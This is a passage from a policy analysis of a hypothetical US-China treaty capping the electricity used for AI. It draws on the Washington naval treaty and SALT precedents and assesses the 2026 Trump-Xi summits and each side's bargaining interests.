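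The Japanese navy wanted 70 percent in large cruisers too. In a telegram published by the State Department, Admiral Katō Kanji objected to the lower figure even though the two governments had virtually agreed on the overall ratio. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936.

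The battleship limits lasted almost 15 years. Fanning writes that limits on smaller ships were harder to enforce because there were several classes and their weights varied. Some Japanese cruisers exceeded the limits while the treaties were still in force. Technology also changed which ships mattered. The diplomats in London paid little attention to aircraft carriers, but by 1941 Japan had a clear lead in them, and they proved more important than battleships in the war that followed.

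### Missile launchers in SALT I

In the early 1970s the United States was the side at risk of being outbuilt. It had added no long-range missiles since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 more land-based ones a year, according to Russian Life (2007). The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of launchers, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the numbers:

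| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most tubes allowed, if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet Union started with 2,358 launchers and the United States with 1,710, a Soviet advantage of 38 percent. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of notes making the American case for the SALT agreement, explains that Washington accepted this gap because the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 within five years. The United States couldn't launch a new type until 1978 or 1979.

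The same notes acknowledge that the Soviet Union may not have intended to add more land-based missiles. In that case, Moscow gave up nothing by accepting the freeze on silos. Its concession was as hard to measure as China's would be if it accepted a cap above its current level.

The United States also kept advantages that the agreement didn't count. It was fitting missiles with multiple warheads, each of which could hit a different target. A missile with ten warheads counted as one launcher, the same as a missile with one warhead. American missiles were also more accurate, so they could destroy a protected target with a smaller warhead.

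The Soviet advantage was throw-weight, the weight of warheads and other payload that a missile can deliver. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so each could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers mastered putting several on one missile. American negotiators therefore wanted to restrict the largest Soviet missiles, and the agreement froze their number. The Soviet side wanted limits on multiple warheads and on American nuclear forces based near Soviet territory. Each country had good reason to say that counting launchers alone misrepresented the other's strength.

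A big advantage of launchers as a unit was that satellites could count them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) says that verification relied on satellite images instead of inspectors on the ground. A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile carries or how accurate it is. Likewise, the cooling equipment on a data center's roof gives a fair idea of how much power the data center uses, but not of how good its chips are.

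### Adding more units

The two countries' next agreement set equal limits and counted more types of weapons. In November 1974 they agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could have multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The first limit counted American bombers, which SALT I had left out, and the second restrained both the American lead in multiple warheads and the Soviet Union's ability to catch up.

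Each added unit needed its own rules. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) lists separate articles for the overall limit, land-based missiles and multiple warheads, along with a protocol on verifying the warhead limit. According to the National Academies, the final text also had to exclude 177 partly dismantled American launchers.

The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments largely kept to its numerical limits until 1986. The 1991 START treaty limited throw-weight directly, along with launchers, bombers and warheads. By then inspectors could visit missile sites, which made warhead limits easier to check.

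### The bargaining over a power cap

In both cases, countries objected to units that left out a rival's main strength. A power cap leaves out compute per megawatt, where the United States leads. If Chinese negotiators followed these precedents, they would ask for a second limit on chips or computation, or for a larger share of the permitted power. American negotiators would want the cap to count idle Chinese power plants and empty data centers.

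The naval talks are the closest parallel to China's ability to outbuild the United States in electricity. Hughes got favorable terms for America's building capacity because much of it had already gone into ships. China's extra power plants are more like shipyards than ships, since they can't add to its AI capacity without chips. China could still bargain with the growth it expects later in the decade, but the United States would have little reason to concede much in return while chips remained scarce in China.

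Negotiators could also compensate a country with something other than gigawatts. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly in exchange for limits on American and British bases. China might similarly accept a tighter power cap in exchange for access to better chips.

If the two countries stopped building, they would have to decide how to treat unfinished sites. Hughes's method of giving credit for work already done would raise the American starting level considerably, because the United States has many data centers under construction.

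### Where the comparison breaks down

Battleships have no civilian use, and the Washington treaty required countries to disarm most surplus ones within six months and to sink them, scrap them or turn them into targets within eighteen. An AI treaty wouldn't require countries to dismantle power plants, because factories and homes need the electricity. China's advantage in building power plants would therefore survive an AI treaty, whereas the Washington treaty left American shipyards without orders for new battleships.

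Computers also improve much faster than battleships did. The Washington treaty set a capital ship's life at 20 years and barred most changes to the guns and side armor of existing ships. It scheduled a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. If AI hardware kept becoming 40 percent more efficient each year, as it has recently, it would be nearly 15 times as efficient after eight years. Negotiators would then have to cut a 30-gigawatt cap to about 2 gigawatts to keep the amount of computation it allows constant.

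## What Washington, Beijing and the AI companies have said, and what each stands to gain

The United States and China held three summits in 2026 and discussed AI at all of them. Neither government has publicly proposed a power cap, and the published accounts of the meetings give no sign that the leaders discussed one. We can therefore only infer what each side would want from a cap, based on its circumstances and what its officials have said on related subjects.

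### The three summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May and agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Liu (2026) found in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two governments meant different things by this. Washington emphasized practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship.

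The leaders agreed to keep talking about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on May 19 that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides didn't discuss chip export controls, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026).

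The American side made a more specific proposal on September 20, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them.

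Xi came to Washington later that week. On September 26 both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, so energy was part of the summit, but as a US export.

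After the third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He said they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

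China's official news agency, Xinhua, mentioned neither the guardrails nor the military commitment in its account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It did report Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump named farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, as areas where the countries could cooperate more. In the public record, that list is about as close as either leader has come to connecting electricity with AI.

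Some agreements commit each country only to what it was willing to do whatever the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, give the example of a 2024 declaration in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The November understanding on military decisions seems to be similar. By contrast, a country would accept a binding power cap only if its rival accepted one too, so a cap would need terms, inspections and some penalty for cheating.

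Few outside observers had expected that much. Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the governments to at least discuss a slowdown. After the September summit, Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that people might remember it as a fatal blunder.

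### Trump on slowing down and on building abroad

In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Trump rejected the idea within days, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might not be achievable. In Shenzhen, on the same day he spoke of minimum guardrails, Trump said he opposed strong regulations to control and suppress the technology and wouldn't allow them.

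On November 20 Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries, saying China would otherwise "take all of them" (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and acknowledged that he hadn't yet discussed the idea with his officials, so it may come to nothing.

If he did impose such a tax, companies would build more sites in the United States, where the grid is already short of power, so a later cap on power use there would take more away from them. But the tax would also discourage them from moving abroad to escape the cap, so it might be useful to a president who wanted a strict one.

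### How each side talks about electricity

OpenAI popularized the phrase "electron gap" in an October 2025 letter to the White House. The company wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States had added only 51, and it urged the United States to build 100 gigawatts a year. Those are nameplate figures, which exaggerate China's lead, and OpenAI was asking for government help with a buildout it would profit from. Still, the letter shows that at least one leading American AI company regards electricity as the area where China could overtake the United States.

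Chinese state media make the same comparison with pride. In the Global Times, Li likens the AI race to a wooden barrel that holds only as much as its shortest stave allows. Li calls electricity Washington's shortest stave, arguing that power shortages stop the United States from making full use of its better chips and models. The metaphor applies equally to China, whose shortest stave is chips, so abundant electricity doesn't make up for China's chip shortage.

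*The Race to Power AI* (2026), an opinion article by Andrey Pochelyntsev in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, appeared four days after the Shenzhen summit. Pochelyntsev credits China with planning data centers and power supply together, and says that building and running a data center in western China costs 50 to 70 percent as much as in the east. He concedes that about 70 percent of the electricity used by Chinese data centers still comes from coal.

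Neither article commits the Chinese government to anything. Official policy is in the five-year plan, the grid companies' budgets and the program that steers data centers west, all of which are about building more. In the accounts of the summits, Xi talked about the security risks of AI and did not mention electricity as a bargaining advantage. But the state press has called abundant power a ticket to the finals of the AI race, so Chinese leaders might find it awkward to explain a treaty that limits the use of that power.

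### What the companies stand to gain

The AI developers calling for a slowdown want to slow the creation of more capable models, which is different from supporting a power cap. A limit on gigawatts would also restrict how many customers they could serve. OpenAI could consistently want both slower development of frontier models and 100 gigawatts of new power a year. Developers with this view would presumably prefer a limit on research or training to one on electricity.

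Anthropic and its allies argue that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and therefore want tight controls on chips, according to Rhodium Group. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones.

A cap would help some companies and hurt others. Owners of existing data centers could charge more for scarce computing, while newcomers would struggle to enter the market. Nvidia would sell fewer chips for new sites, but customers who couldn't get more power would pay high prices for chips that do more with each watt. Huawei would have the most to lose from a treaty that let American chips back into China, because its customers would choose chips for efficiency.

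### What an American negotiator would want

An American negotiator might favor a cap measured in megawatts because it would close off China's most plausible way of catching up, which is to run large numbers of weak chips on cheap power. But the cap would also restrict a much larger American buildout. On the central estimates for 2030, an equal cap of 30 gigawatts would cut American capacity by 40 gigawatts and leave China's unchanged.

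Whether that price is worth paying depends on how far ahead the United States would be without a treaty. Rhodium Group estimated the ratio between all the computing capacity in the United States and the capacity available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip output | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent chips through large American cloud providers | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
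| Strict enforcement of controls on chips and rentals | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Under an equal power cap low enough to bind both countries, the US lead in compute in 2030 would be roughly 5 to 1, because that is the assumed ratio of compute per megawatt. For Washington, this is much worse than a lead of 17 to 1 and clearly better only than one of 3 to 1. Even then, some of the Chinese companies' computing would be in American-owned data centers outside China, beyond the reach of a cap on power inside China. Protecting the lead is therefore a weak reason for Washington to agree to a cap this decade. It would be a stronger reason in the 2030s if China learned to make chips in very large numbers without making them much more efficient.

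In September the AI companies gave the better American reason for a cap, which is that both countries are moving too fast to be safe. A government that believed this would accept a smaller lead in exchange for time. The present administration has so far rejected the slowdown, though it still worries about incidents.

Domestic politics could change the calculation. Roughly two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centers, according to a New York Times/Siena poll cited in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026). Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026) reports that voters expressed considerable hostility to the buildout in the November midterms, which went badly for Trump's party.

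If moratoria and grid delays set the American buildout back by two years, the United States would give up 16 gigawatts under a 30-gigawatt cap in 2030, instead of 40. A president could also tell voters that the treaty spares them data centers they didn't want and that China had to make the same promise.

Chinese negotiators can read about local opposition to data centers in American newspapers. If that opposition is going to stop the data centers anyway, Beijing has less reason to make concessions in return for a US promise not to build them. American diplomats had the same problem in the 1927 naval talks, when they bargained over cruisers that had not been funded. Washington would have the most leverage when it could clearly build more data centers but was willing not to.

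### What a Chinese negotiator would want

China's interest in a cap is nearly the opposite of America's. On computation alone, Beijing should find an equal cap of 30 gigawatts attractive, because it would restrain American companies years before it restrained Chinese ones and would cut the American lead in computation by more than half by 2030.

But China would give up its advantage in electricity, the one input it has in plenty. Once both countries had reached the cap, China could narrow the gap in computation only with better chips, and chip design and manufacturing are where export controls hurt it most.

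A cap could also hinder China's plans to supply AI to other countries. On the weekend that Trump rejected a slowdown, Xi proposed a Chinese-led network of open-source AI for developing economies at a summit in New Delhi. Open models can run on computers anywhere, so users abroad wouldn't necessarily need Chinese electricity. But if a company in Inner Mongolia sold cheap AI services to Brazil or Kenya from its own data centers, those services would compete with domestic AI use for the same capped power.

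How patient Beijing can be depends on what it expects from its chip industry. If Chinese factories make many more chips of about the same efficiency, China would have more computing power without a cap, so it would give up more by accepting one. If the chips instead become much more efficient, China could do more computation under the same cap, and its gap with the United States would no longer be fixed.

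American officials think either kind of progress is far off. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in chips, and Trump puts the American lead at ten years. Chiu (2026) is more worried in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*. China's new immersion lithography machines aren't yet ready for production, but Chiu argues that continued servicing by American and allied companies is speeding up their development.

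If Bessent is right, China will wait a long time for plentiful chips of its own and could benefit from a cap that holds the United States back in the meantime. If Beijing were more optimistic about its chips, it would still want the cap now but would want it to expire before they became plentiful. Washington would prefer the opposite timing, because US companies would lose most in the early years and any protection against a Chinese surge would come later. The two sides might therefore find it as hard to agree on the treaty's length as on the number of gigawatts.

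### Would China accept second place?

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an October essay in the legal publication Lawfare, that China won't agree to any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. Under the bargain, which they call "trade throttling for pacing," Washington would hold off on throttling in return for both countries slowing down.

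Their premise fits an equal power cap fairly well. Both countries would be allowed the same number of gigawatts, but once both reached the cap, China would have about a fifth of America's computation. An exchange in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) suggests how this might look from Beijing. The American columnist remarked to a counterpart there that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. This is only one remark, but the worry is reasonable for the weaker party.

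The premise may not hold, though. China is in second place now, and on most estimates it would be further behind in 2030 without a treaty than with one. A government that compared those two outcomes might well accept the deal. To refuse, it would have to believe that it could catch up in an open race, or object to writing its inferiority into a treaty. Japan accepted a smaller fleet by treaty in 1922 and gave notice twelve years later that it would withdraw. That history suggests that "permanently" matters more to the argument than "second place", and that a short treaty might not need much of a threat behind it.

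Washington would most obviously threaten to throttle chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing, because it already restricts all three. Strict enforcement could hurt China. Rhodium Group estimates that it would double the American lead in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the lead could be 17:1 or only 5:1, depending on how many chips China makes for itself. The threat is therefore most effective in the next year or two, and Chinese investment in chip factories weakens it.

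A threat also has to be conditional to work as leverage. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centers. The department announced this as policy and asked China for nothing in return. Since Greer had kept export controls out of the September talks, Beijing has had little reason to think a concession on AI would get the controls lifted. For Goldstein and Salib's plan to work, American officials would have to say what China could do to get the controls eased, and Congress would have to let them ease them.

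Skeptics doubt that China wants relief from US export controls badly enough to bargain for it. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment from the think tank Chatham House, argues that controls on chips and hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. Chinese commentators say further curbs would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Trivium China, a research firm, concluded in May that easing the controls was no longer one of Beijing's top priorities, since Beijing has itself been restricting imports of American chips.

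Stanciuc, however, describes export controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Both could be true if China cares more about chipmaking tools than chips. Trivium finds the push for self-reliance strongest where domestic alternatives already exist, even inferior ones. China has such an alternative in Huawei's chips, but its own lithography machines aren't ready for production. The most effective constraint may therefore be on the servicing and parts that Chinese chip factories still get from abroad.

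China can restrict exports too. After the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China limited exports of rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and magnets need. A year later the White House was still trying to get shipments back to normal. Rhodium Group expects that Washington won't fully commit to strict controls, partly because it fears retaliation. General trade pressure, such as higher tariffs, would also put the truce at risk over a subject the two governments have barely started to discuss.

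MacCarthy and Schonander object to the whole approach. They want a regular exchange between technical experts about testing and safety methods, without negotiation or concessions. They think the two governments first need to rebuild a minimum of trust, and point to a failed 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials. This is good advice for a dialogue on incidents, but such an exchange can't produce a power cap, because neither country would switch off data centers just from hearing about the other's best practices.

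### Possible trades

Negotiators could start with unequal power caps, such as 30 gigawatts for China and 15 for the United States, which would allow roughly equal computation at today's average efficiency. Beijing could then say that it hadn't accepted second place. An American president would have to defend a treaty that let China use twice as much power for AI and could put China ahead if its chips improved. Reducing China's share as its chips improved would remove that risk but penalize Chinese companies for becoming more efficient.

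The logic of selling chips in return for a power limit is clearer. When Trump decided in 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the former White House official Rush Doshi warned that the decision was "possibly decisive in the AI race" because of China's strengths in engineering and electricity generation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A power limit would address only the concern about electricity.

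AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes matching the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, to keep the American advantage fixed. It also acknowledges that the number of chips matters as much as their quality. A power cap would limit the number that China could run, and Washington would know the maximum in advance. If China filled 10 gigawatts with H200s, it would have about 8 million H100-equivalents, compared with 5 million from chips of its current average efficiency.

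The main American objection would be that the trade is hard to reverse. China could quickly abandon a power limit and keep the chips, and it has the spare electricity to run them. Washington could reduce the danger by delivering chips in small batches and stopping if inspectors found a violation, but each batch would still add to the chips China could use in a breakout.

There may also be little demand for such a trade now. AI Frontiers reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s, but Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders". Beijing has discouraged its companies from using Nvidia chips at home, which would explain the difference. MacCarthy and Schonander say the US government shouldn't even consider exchanging more powerful chips for Chinese restraint on AI. China might be more interested in chipmaking tools, but those would help it get more compute from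 each megawatt, which is the advantage the United States keeps under a power cap.

The governments could instead agree in advance to revise the cap on a schedule. This would answer the objection to permanence, and Beijing would give up almost nothing by accepting a short first period. The formula for revising the cap would be harder to agree on. If the cap fell each year to offset the 40 percent annual improvement in American chips, American computation would stay level. But Chinese efficiency improves by only about 11 percent a year on the assumptions used for 2030, so once the cap began to limit China, its permitted computation would shrink by about a fifth every year. Beijing would want its cap to fall more slowly, and the negotiators would again be arguing about whether to set different power limits for the two countries.

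Exchanging information would be a much smaller step and would fit the existing dialogue. Bessent said in September that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. If each government declared the location and power of its largest AI sites, both could better estimate what they would lose under a cap. China might still decline, since the declarations would show how little of its electricity it can use for AI.
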